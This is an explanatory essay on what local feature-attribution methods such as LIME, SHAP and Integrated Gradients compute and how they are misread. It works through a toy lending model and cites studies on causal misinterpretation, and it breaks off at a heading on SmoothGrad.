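# What local feature-attribution methods can and cannot tell people about AI model decisions

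## What does a feature attribution say about a single decision?

Local feature-attribution methods try to explain a machine-learning model's output for a single case, such as one loan application, by giving each input a number meant to describe its part in the result. The best known are LIME and SHAP, which alter the inputs and record how the output changes, and Integrated Gradients, which uses the slope of the output with respect to each input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis among the areas where researchers have applied such methods. The methods are appealing because a person can take in a short list of numbers, while a modern model may be far too large for anyone to read.

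A feature is an input to the model, such as an applicant's income, a pixel in an image or a word in a document. The model uses the features to compute a score, such as an estimated probability that a borrower will default. The score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold, such as the highest probability of default at which the lender will approve a loan. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) stress in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that a decision can differ from what the prediction alone would suggest. For example, a lender may grant credit to someone with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough.

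A global explanation describes the model over a whole population, for example which features it uses most across all applicants, while a local explanation concerns one case. A feature that hardly matters across the population can still determine the outcome of a particular application.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer by Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), illustrates local attribution with a patient whose risk is 15%, compared with 10% for the average patient. SHAP might assign +2 percentage points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medications, which add up to the 5-point difference. Each number shows whether the feature raised or lowered the risk estimate, and by how much.

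Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the formal version. For a model $F$, a case $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a baseline $x'$, an attribution is a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the output $F(x)$. The baseline is the reference against which the method compares the case: the average patient in the example above, or often an all-black picture for an image model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients also have a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the case's output minus the baseline's:

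$$a_1 + \dots + a_n = F(x) - F(x')$$

This definition depends on what "contribution" means. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives the example of lending, where attributions show how influential each feature was in the decision on a specific applicant. But "influential" could mean several things, and a feature's attribution can differ considerably depending on which is meant, even for a very small model.

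### One refusal, four questions

Suppose a lender's model uses two features, income and savings, both in arbitrary units, and its score is the smaller of the two. The lender approves any application with a score of 2 or more. An applicant with income 1 and savings 2 scores 1, so the lender refuses her. Real credit models are much bigger, but in many of them, as in this one, the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

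Someone who sees an attribution of this refusal might take it to answer any of four questions:

1. How does the gap between this score and a reference score divide among the features?
2. How does the score respond to a small change in a feature?
3. What change would reverse the decision?
4. What causes the real-world outcome, such as default?

Dividing the gap requires a reference, which here is an applicant with income 3 and savings 3, who scores 3. The refused applicant scores 2 points less, and SHAP splits that −2 between her two features by changing them from the reference values to hers one at a time. If income changes first, the score drops from 3 to 1, and changing savings then makes no difference. If savings changes first, the score drops from 3 to 2, and changing income then lowers it to 1. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders, which gives income −1.5 and savings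 −0.5.

Other splits also add up correctly. Integrated Gradients, with the same reference, assigns the whole −2 to income and nothing to savings. Sundararajan and colleagues work through the same function, the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero and a case of (1, 3). Their own method, Integrated Gradients, again assigns everything to the smaller input, while the averaging method gives each input half. They concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more broadly that the Shapley value, the game-theory rule behind SHAP for sharing a payoff among players, solves a problem that does not match the uses people propose for the answer.

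Small changes in the applicant's own circumstances give different numbers. Raising her income from 1 to 1.1 raises the score by 0.1, while raising or lowering her savings by 0.1 leaves the score at 1. The slopes are therefore 1 for income and 0 for savings, even though SHAP gave savings −0.5. SHAP's number is still valid because it reflects what would happen at the reference income of 3, where having savings of 2 instead of 3 would lower the score by 1. At this applicant's income of 1, the same difference in savings has no effect.

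Bilodeau and colleagues warn more generally that, for methods like SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a positive attribution does not necessarily mean that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a zero attribution does not necessarily mean that the output is insensitive to the feature. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a doctor who sees that SHAP values for age increase with age across many patients, and concludes that a particular patient's predicted risk would be higher if that patient were older. This inference can fail because the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, may also depend on age. It does hold for additive models, where each feature contributes separately to the score and the change in a feature's SHAP value equals the change in the score, but the lender's model is not additive.

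**Reversing the decision** depends on the threshold as well as the score. If the applicant raises her income to 2, her score rises to 2 and the lender approves. If she raises only her savings, her score stays at 1 however much she saves. The slopes happen to pick out the right feature here, but they don't show how far she must raise it or whether that would be enough. If the threshold were 2.5, her score, both attributions and both slopes would be the same, but raising her income alone would no longer work, because her savings of 2 cap the score at 2. She would need to raise both, and no calculation based on the score alone could show that this had changed.

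Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a model with three yes-or-no features and a decision threshold of 1. For a case that scores 22, SHAP gives the features weights of 6, 6 and 10. Removing the feature with the largest weight lowers the score to 2, which is still above the threshold, so that feature has no effect on the decision.

Computing the attribution for the decision itself, coded as 1 or 0, fixes the example, since the third feature's weight falls to zero and the other two get 0.5 each. But the original rule requires changing both features, and a different rule under which changing either is enough produces the same weights. Similarly, someone who learns only that income and loan amount mattered most in a refusal can't tell whether changing one would be enough, whether she must change both, or whether even both would fall short. The paper doesn't count this against the methods,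 whose designers set out to explain scores.

Which of these questions matters depends on whether the person asking is an analyst, who reviews, checks or repairs the model or its decisions (such as a fraud reviewer or a developer), or the affected person, about whom the decision is made. Fernández-Loría and colleagues think "income is below average" could be a reasonable answer for a manager who wants to know why the system rejected a credit application. The same answer may be of little use to the applicant if she wants to know how to get the credit.

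### Explaining the model and explaining the world

The first three questions are about a function, and anyone with access to the lender's system can answer them by changing an input and watching the output. That test can't establish what causes borrowers to default. Suppose that past borrowers with low savings defaulted more often because illness or job loss had both drained their savings and stopped their repayments. Savings would be a valid predictor for a model trained on those borrowers, and an attribution showing that the model used savings would be accurate. But topping up applicants' savings might barely change the default rate. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) says that "explanation" in this field generally refers to how a model works rather than how the world works.

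SHAP's documentation includes an example of how attributions can differ from causal effects. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription product, so they knew the true effect of every feature, and trained a model to predict who would renew. According to SHAP, customers who reported more bugs had a higher predicted chance of renewing. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into one slightly reduced it. The pattern arose because customers who needed the product more also reported more bugs and renewed more often, and the model had no data on need. Discounts had a small positive effect on renewal, but the model associated them with lower renewal because the sales force gave large discounts to customers who looked likely to leave.

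Advertising spending is perhaps the more worrying case in that example. It had no effect on renewal either, and the model's data included the relevant features, usage and recent upgrades. The model still relied on advertising as a summary of those two features. SHAP correctly showed what the model had learned in each case. It also matched the true effect fairly well for one feature, the state of the regional economy, which was independent of the other features and of any hidden factors.

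Padmanabhan and colleagues describe the same problem with real patients. A risk model learned to treat asthma patients as being at lower risk of complications because it didn't account for the aggressive care they usually get. A faithful attribution for one of these patients would show asthma lowering the risk score. An analyst checking the model would want to see that, but a doctor who took it to mean that asthma itself lowers risk might withhold the care that produced the pattern.

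Attributions can also mislead when variables share a common effect, as well as when they share a hidden common cause. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which diabetes and a second variable both influence a measured quantity. High values of the second variable get negative Shapley values, as if it protected against diabetes. This can happen even if it has no protective effect, because a measurement that the second variable already accounts for is weaker evidence of the disease.

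*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the causal reading of attributions a pervasive failure and lists examples from published applied papers, including the claim that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% treated the output as evidence of how features relate to the true outcome, instead of to the model's prediction of it. The rate was 16.1% in leading journals, or about 9 of 56 papers, which implies a bit over half in the rest of the sample. The coding depends on wording, and some authors may have written "raises churn" as shorthand for "raises predicted churn". Still, one of the papers that Wang and colleagues describe, on what satisfies hotel guests,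 uses its SHAP explanations to motivate actions by managers, which only makes sense if the claim is about the guests.

Wang and colleagues also tested how badly the inference fails, using 81 simulated datasets in which they knew the true relationships. For each dataset, they trained the best model they could find and checked whether its attributions moved in the same direction as the true outcome when a feature changed, and whether they ranked the features in the right order of importance. SHAP and LIME both did well on average. But in the worst datasets, LIME got the direction right only about half the time, no better than chance, and the correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one fell to about 0.5. Among the properties of the data, correlated features were the main cause of poor results.

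High accuracy did not rule out these failures, because models that predict equally well can use the features differently. In one dataset, the same feature's rank varied from 1st to 11th out of 20 across ten models with accuracies within 3 percentage points of each other.

Attributions can still help people study the world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right version of SHAP depends on the purpose. An applicant refused a loan needs an attribution that is true to the bank's model, while a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants one that is true to the data. In a test that combined real gene measurements with a simulated response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes, a version of SHAP that spreads credit among correlated features found more of the 40 than a version that credits only the features the model uses. The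 result is only a ranking of genes for further testing.

Wang and colleagues recommend a similar role, using attributions to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. They also suggest training several models of similar accuracy and checking whether their attributions agree, which doesn't require knowing the truth. In their simulations, agreement on SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with getting the order of importance right, but only 0.33 with getting the direction right. The check is therefore a decent guide to which features matter in the data, but a rather poor one to whether more of a feature means more or less of the outcome.

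## How do perturbation-based methods compute their scores?

Perturbation-based methods change the inputs of a case, run the model on each changed version, and turn the outputs into one number per feature. They don't require access to the model's internals, so the same code can explain a random forest, a neural network or a vendor's system that a lender can only query. LIME and SHAP both work this way, but they change the inputs differently and combine the outputs differently, so their numbers mean different things.

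### LIME fits a simple model around the case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Their idea was that even when a model is too complicated to summarise as a whole, a much simpler model may match it well near a single case. To explain one prediction, LIME:

1. describes the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of similar pixels in an image;
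2. makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts switched off (deleted words or greyed-out patches);
3. runs the model on every copy and records the output;
4. gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original;
5. fits a linear model, using at most $K$ of the parts, to the weighted outputs;
6. reports the coefficients of that linear model as the attributions.

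In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(F(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/w^2}$$

Here $F$ is the model, $x$ is the case and $z$ runs over the altered copies. For each copy, $g$ takes as input only which parts are on or off. The penalty $\Omega$ is zero if $g$ uses $K$ parts or fewer and infinite otherwise. Trying every choice of $K$ parts would take too long, so LIME first picks $K$ parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

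The neighbourhood width $w$ controls how quickly the weights fall with the distance $D$. A copy at distance $w$ from the case gets a weight of 0.37, and a copy at distance $2w$ gets 0.02. The linear model describes the immediate surroundings of the case when $w$ is small and an average over a wide region when $w$ is large. The right width depends on how large a region the person wants to know about.

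Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. For one post, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An analyst who saw only the accuracy figure would probably have trusted this classifier.

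The same paper describes two ways the method can fail. First, switching parts of the input on and off may not capture what the model does. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", for example, no patch of the image is responsible. Second, the model's output may curve so sharply near the case that no linear model fits it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model matches the outputs on the altered copies and showing users the result.

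### What LIME does with tables by default

For tabular data such as loan applications, LIME's public software by default divides each numerical feature into four ranges with equal numbers of training cases, as described in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020). To make an altered copy, it picks one of the four ranges at random for each feature and then draws a value from within that range. The linear model's only inputs are whether each feature of the copy falls in the same range as in the original. Each attribution therefore applies to a statement such as "savings are between 1.5 and 2.5", and two applicants whose features all fall in the same ranges get the same attributions, apart from sampling noise.

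The default neighbourhood is also much wider than the word "local" implies. For $d$ features, the default width is $\sqrt{0.75d}$, and a copy that falls outside the original's range on $k$ features gets a weight of $e^{-k/(1.5d)}$. A copy outside the range on every feature therefore still gets a weight of $e^{-2/3}$, or about 0.51, compared with 1 for a copy inside the range on all of them.

When the width is very large, all the copies count equally, and Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for a feature's attribution simplifies to the average output for copies inside the original's range on that feature, minus the average output for copies outside it. The attribution therefore compares ranges rather than measuring a slope. If the model is linear and the applicant's savings are in the middle of the distribution, the two averages can be nearly equal, and savings can get an attribution near zero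 even though the model depends on savings everywhere.

Garreau and von Luxburg find that with enough copies (the default is 5,000), the attributions settle to fixed values, and features the model doesn't use get zero. But the attributions don't necessarily add up to the model's output. The software also draws each feature independently, so it can create an applicant with a very high income and a very low tax bill, even if no such person exists in the data. Shrinking the width isn't an easy way to make the method more local, because all the attributions go to zero as the width does, and an attribution can change sign along the way.

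### LIME on the refused applicant

A version of LIME without ranges is easier to follow by hand. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, draw the altered copies from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on the case, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every feature. Nearby copies are then more common to begin with, so they need no extra weight, and $\sigma$ takes over the role of neighbourhood width. The method fits an ordinary linear regression to the outputs, with no limit on the number of features. With many copies, the coefficient of feature $i$ approaches

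$$\beta_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}\big(a_i, F(a)\big)}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(a)\right]$$

where $a$ is a random copy. The second equality says that the coefficient is the average slope of the model over the copies.

The lender's model from the previous section scores an application by the smaller of income and savings, and the refused applicant has income 1 and savings 2. Wherever income is the smaller of the two, the slope for income is 1 and the slope for savings is 0, and the reverse is true where savings is smaller. The average slope for income is therefore the share of copies in which income is smaller than savings. Savings minus income has a mean of $2 - 1 = 1$ across the copies and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so

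$$\beta_{\text{income}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{savings}} = 1 - \beta_{\text{income}}$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value.

| Width $\sigma$ | $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2})$ | Income | Savings | Linear model's score for the applicant | Copies with negative income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.83 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.00 | almost none |
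| 1 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.41 | −0.24 | 37% |

All three pairs of coefficients are correct as average slopes. At width 1, income is the smaller feature for 76% of the copies, and for those copies a small increase in income would raise the score by the same amount. At width 0.25, income is the smaller feature for almost every copy, as it is for the applicant, so the coefficients nearly match her own slopes of 1 and 0. At width 3, the coefficient for savings is 0.41 because the copies cover a large region in which savings is often the smaller feature, so it doesn't mean that more savings would help her.

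The last two columns show the drawbacks of the wide neighbourhood. The linear model's score for the applicant is the average score over the copies, which at width 3 is −0.24, although her real score is 1. More than a third of those copies have a negative income, so the average depends heavily on how the model being explained scores impossible applicants.

### SHAP divides a gap between features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, with the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff they share. To compute Shapley values, SHAP needs a value $v(S)$ for every set $S$ of features, the model's output when only the features in $S$ are "present". A present feature keeps its value from the case being explained, and an absent feature gets a substitute value. The simplest substitute is the feature's value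 in a single reference case.

The reference applicant from the previous section has income 3 and savings 3. With this reference, the value is 3 when neither feature is present, 1 when only income is present, 2 when only savings is present, and 1 when both are present.

The attribution $\phi_i$ of feature $i$ is the average change in $v$ when that feature joins the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

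The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ arrive before $i$. With two features, each of them arrives first in half the orders, so the formula gives the same split as in the previous section:

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12(1-3) + \tfrac12(1-2) = -1.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{savings}} = \tfrac12(2-3) + \tfrac12(1-1) = -0.5$$

Now suppose the reference is an applicant with income 0 and savings 0. The value is 0 with neither feature present and also 0 with only one, because the smaller of the two is still 0. It rises to 1 when both are present. Each feature adds nothing if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second, so

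$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \phi_{\text{savings}} = \tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(1) = 0.5$$

The attributions for both features have changed sign, although the applicant and the model are the same in both calculations. The first calculation divides the 2 points by which she scores below someone with 3 of each, and the second divides the 1 point by which she scores above someone with 0 of each. In the second, neither feature adds any points without the other, so an equal split seems natural.

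### The axioms, and what they leave open

The main argument for the Shapley formula is that it is the only one with certain properties. Lundberg and Lee consider attributions that describe the output as a starting value plus one number for each present feature, and they ask for three things:

- **Local accuracy**: this is completeness under another name, with the starting value as the baseline's output.
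- **Missingness**: a feature that is already absent from the case gets zero.
- **Consistency**: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its attribution doesn't fall.

Consistency is the least obvious of these, but an older method for decision trees shows why someone might want it. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small models of disease risk. The first gives a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20. The second model adds 10 for anyone with a cough, which raises the average to 25 and makes cough matter more than it does in the first model.

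For a patient with both fever and cough, the Saabas method follows the tree from top to bottom and credits each feature with the change in average risk at its split. The first tree splits on fever and then on cough. The average risk goes from 20 to 40 to 80, so cough gets 40. The second tree splits on cough first, and the average goes from 25 to 50 to 90, so cough gets only 25 even though it has a larger effect than in the first tree. SHAP averages over both orders and gives cough 30 in the first tree and 35 in the second, while fever gets 30 in both.

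Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first tree to 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also SHAP's answer. This modestly supports the formula, since the two symptoms have identical roles in that model and most rules that treat features symmetrically would give the same answer.

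The uniqueness result determines how to get from the values $v(S)$ to the attributions, but not what $v(S)$ should be. For example, the references (3, 3) and (0, 0) give attributions with opposite signs, and both results satisfy all three properties. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that every version of SHAP satisfies the axioms for its own $v$, and warn against confusing this with satisfying them for the model. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also shows that being complete and linear does not make a method's attributions a good guide to the model's behaviour near the case.

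### Avoiding $2^d$ feature sets

Each feature can be present or absent, so $d$ features form $2^d$ sets, and the exact formula needs the value of every set. The lender's model has two features and so only four sets. A model with 20 features has about a million, and one with 100 has about $10^{30}$, too many for any computer to work through. Practical versions of SHAP either sample the sets or use the structure of a particular type of model.

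**KernelSHAP** samples the sets and works for any model. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the solution to a regression like LIME's, where a linear model predicts $v(S)$ from which features are present, provided that the penalty is zero and each set has the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The empty set and the full set would get infinite weight, so in practice the linear model has to match both exactly. In the lending example with reference (3, 3), income alone changes the score by −2 and savings alone by −1. Those sum to −3, but the attributions must sum to −2. The two one-feature sets have equal weight, so the regression splits the difference of 1 evenly, giving −1.5 for income and −0.5 for savings, as before. With more features, KernelSHAP runs the regression on a sample of the sets, so its output is an estimate that varies somewhat from run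 to run.

LIME gives a copy less weight the further it is from the case, but SHAP doesn't, because it accounts for the whole difference in the model's output between the reference and the case. With 10 features, SHAP gives a set of one feature 70 times the weight of a set of five, and the same weight as a set of nine. A copy of the applicant with nine features replaced therefore counts as much as a copy with only one replaced. Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's usual weights, which they call heuristic, don't recover the Shapley values.

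**TreeSHAP** is for decision trees and models that add up many trees, which are common for tabular data. A single feature set is easy to evaluate in a tree. The algorithm follows the case's branch at splits on present features and averages both branches at splits on absent ones, weighting each branch by the number of training cases that took it. In the first disease model, with only fever present, it follows the "fever" branch and then averages 80 and 0 to get 40.

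Doing this separately for every set would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP goes down each tree once and tracks what share of the sets of each size would reach each leaf, which is enough to compute the Shapley values. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, this reduces the running time from order $TL2^d$ to order $TLD^2$. Lundberg and colleagues report that it explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) presents a later version called TreeExplainer. TreeSHAP's scores are exact for the chosen $v$, so they don't have KernelSHAP's sampling noise.

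Other models have shortcuts too. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution is just the feature's coefficient times the difference between the case's value and the average value. A company that must explain each transaction within milliseconds can train a second model to predict the Shapley values directly, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) does for fraud detection. Training the second model takes a lot of computation, but afterwards it produces each explanation in a single pass.

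### What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

Most models can't accept missing values, so SHAP has to fill in absent features. Suppose the lender has only two past applicants on file, one with the same income (1) and savings (2) as the refused applicant, and one with income 3 and savings 3. The table gives the refused applicant's attributions under five ways of filling in absent features from these two records.

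| Absent features take | Income | Savings | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| the average values, 2 and 2.5 | −1 | 0 | one reference case can stand for "no information" |
| any value in the feature's range, with equal probability | −0.83 | −0.08 | the distribution of the data doesn't matter |
| values from the file, drawn separately for each feature | −0.625 | −0.125 | absent features are independent of all other features |
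| values from the file, drawn together from one past applicant (**marginal**) | −0.75 | −0.25 | absent features are independent of present ones |
| values from past applicants who match on the present features (**conditional**) | −0.5 | −0.5 | the file shows accurately which values go together |

The marginal and conditional versions are the most common in practice, according to Chen and colleagues. Both start from the average score of the two past applicants, which is $(1+3)/2 = 2$, and both give a value of 1 when only income is present, because an income of 1 limits the score to 1. They differ when only savings is present. The marginal version combines savings of 2 with each income on file, which gives scores of 1 and 2 and an average of 1.5. The conditional version notices that the only past applicant with savings of 2 had an income of 1, so it gives a value of 1. The attributions follow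 from the same formula as before:

$$\text{marginal:}\quad \phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12(1-2) + \tfrac12(1-1.5) = -0.75, \qquad \phi_{\text{savings}} = \tfrac12(1.5-2) + \tfrac12(1-1) = -0.25$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad \phi_{\text{income}} = \phi_{\text{savings}} = \tfrac12(1-2) + \tfrac12(1-1) = -0.5$$

Savings gets more credit in the conditional version because knowing her savings reveals her income. The conditional version can even give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues cite a model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. Marginal SHAP would have given body mass index a score of zero, but conditional SHAP ranked it as highly important because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use.

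The marginal version has the opposite weakness. It scored an applicant with income 3 and savings 2, although nobody on file is like that. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that such implausible cases can produce misleading attributions, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) says that marginal and fixed-reference methods overemphasise the model's algebra relative to the data's statistical structure. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose, as with the refused applicant and the biologist in the previous section. For example, someone checking whether a lender's model relies on a protected characteristic through correlated features may prefer the conditional version, which can reveal such links.

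A fixed reference is the simplest option, but the attributions can then depend on arbitrary choices, such as how the data is coded. Chen and colleagues explain a linear model's output for the same man under two codings of gender. With a reference of all zeros, gender gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 in the equivalent model where male is coded as 1. An average reference fixes this example but introduces a reference person who is half male and half female. In images, a pixel that matches the reference can get an attribution of 0, however important it is.

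The conditional version is much harder to compute. If the present features include a height of 5.879 feet, hardly anyone in the data will match, and with several such features the only match may be the case itself. Software therefore has to estimate the missing values with another model, and its errors are hard to check because nobody knows the true conditional distribution. Causal versions use a diagram of which features cause which others, but for most applications no one has a reliable diagram.

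The name SHAP covers several of these options. Lundberg and Lee defined it with conditional expectations, then assumed that the features were independent to make it computable, which turns it into the marginal version. TreeSHAP has a "path-dependent" form, which averages the branches as described above and roughly approximates the conditional version, and an "interventional" form, which computes the marginal version. Two analysts could therefore correctly report different "SHAP values" for the same tree model and the same applicant.

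People using the marginal version must also choose which cases fill in the blanks. Chen and colleagues give the example of comparing an older man only with other older men, which explains why his predicted mortality differs from theirs and removes most of the effect of age. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues include versions that keep only cases with a particular output. A lender could compare a refused applicant only with approved ones. In the two-person file, only the applicant with income 3 and savings 3 would pass the threshold of 2, so the attributions go back to −1.5 and −0.5.

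## How do gradient-based methods compute their scores?

Gradient-based methods start from the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. A neural network is a series of simple steps, and software can find the slopes for all the features at once by working backwards through those steps from the output. This backward pass takes only a little longer than running the model, however many features there are, while LIME and KernelSHAP must run the model again for every altered copy of the input. In *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), the gradient took 0.02 seconds per image on an image classifier, compared with 6.71 seconds for KernelSHAP.

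### The gradient, and gradient times input

The gradient of a model $F$ at a case $x$ is the list of its slopes there:

$$\nabla F(x) = \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1}(x), \dots, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_n}(x)\right)$$

Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a linear model, the slopes are the coefficients. For the refused applicant, whose score is the smaller of her income (1) and her savings (2), the gradient is (1, 0).

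Slopes depend on units. If the lender recorded income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the slope for income would be 1,000 times smaller, although nothing about the applicant or the decision would have changed. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value removes this problem, and gives a method called gradient times input:

$$a_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

For a linear model, gradient times input is the coefficient times the value, which Sundararajan and colleagues say practitioners regularly inspect when debugging predictions. For the refused applicant, it gives 1 × 1 = 1 for income and 2 × 0 = 0 for savings. These add up to her score because the lender's model doubles its output when both inputs double. Gradient times input adds up to the output for any model that scales in this way, but not for many others. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025),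 two other methods, DeepLIFT and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), are equivalent to gradient times input under certain conditions, with a baseline of zero and no constant terms in the network.

### Saturation

Suppose a different lender's model uses only savings, and counts them up to a cap of 1. Its output is

$$f(s) = 1 - \max(1 - s,\, 0)$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as savings go from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. An applicant with savings of 2 scores 1, and an applicant with no savings scores 0. Savings are the only feature, so they must account for the whole difference. But the slope at savings of 2 is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both give savings an attribution of zero.

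This is the saturation problem, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduce with the same formula. They propose a requirement, called sensitivity, that a feature should get a non-zero attribution if a case and its baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs. They also report that saturation causes gradients to highlight irrelevant parts of real photographs. The zero slope correctly describes the effect of a small change in savings, but it can't explain why this applicant scores higher than someone with no savings.

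### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by adding up slopes all the way from the baseline $x'$ to the case, along a straight line:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope for feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is how far the feature moves. In the capped model, with a baseline of zero, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. Savings move a distance of 2, so their attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole difference between the model's outputs at the baseline and at the input.

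In practice, software averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference in outputs, as completeness requires, and using more points if they don't.

Ideally, the baseline contains no signal and produces an output near zero, like the black picture for image models. For text, the same paper uses a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word, even though no real word has that representation. The points between the baseline and the input can also be unrealistic. A line from a black picture passes through dimmed copies of the photograph, and for a yes-or-no feature such as home ownership, it passes through values between yes and no that no real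 applicant could have.

### Why Integrated Gradients and SHAP disagree about the applicant

With the reference applicant at income 3 and savings 3, the line to the refused applicant consists of the points $(3 - 2\alpha,\ 3 - \alpha)$. Income is the smaller feature at every point after the start, so its slope is 1 and the slope for savings is 0:

$$\text{IG}_{\text{income}} = (1-3)\times 1 = -2, \qquad \text{IG}_{\text{savings}} = (2-3)\times 0 = 0$$

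From a reference of (0, 0), the points are $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$. Income is again the smaller feature throughout, so the attributions are 1 for income and 0 for savings. The table compares these with SHAP's results and adds a third reference, with income 4 and savings 3.

| Reference (income, savings) | Difference to divide | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | −2 | −2, 0 | −1.5, −0.5 |
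| (0, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (4, 3) | −2 | −1.5, −0.5 | −1.5, −0.5 |

Every row adds up correctly for both methods. Each method can be seen as moving from the reference to the applicant in small steps and crediting each change in the score to the feature that moved. The credits always add up to the score at the end minus the score at the start, but the route determines which feature gets the credit. Integrated Gradients takes the diagonal, where both features change together. SHAP averages the two routes that change one feature completely before the other. One of those routes, unlike the diagonal, passes through applicants whose savings are the limiting feature, so SHAP gives savings some of the credit.

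In the third row, the line starts from income 4 and savings 3. Savings are the smaller feature for the first half of the line and income for the second half, so savings get −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 and income gets −3 × 0.5 = −1.5. The reference applicant's score is still 3 and SHAP's numbers are the same as before, but Integrated Gradients now attributes a quarter of the difference to savings instead of income.

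Axioms don't settle which route is right. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a proof that only methods based on routes like these satisfy a set of four axioms that includes completeness, and they prove that the straight line is the only single route that always treats interchangeable features equally. SHAP also treats them equally, but the uniqueness result doesn't apply to it because it averages over several routes. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four new sets of axioms that each single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. SHAP has its own supporting axioms. The practical differences may matter more. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, following a single SHAP route takes 10,000 runs of the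 model, one for each pixel, while Integrated Gradients takes a few hundred gradients at most.

### SmoothGrad and its link to LIME

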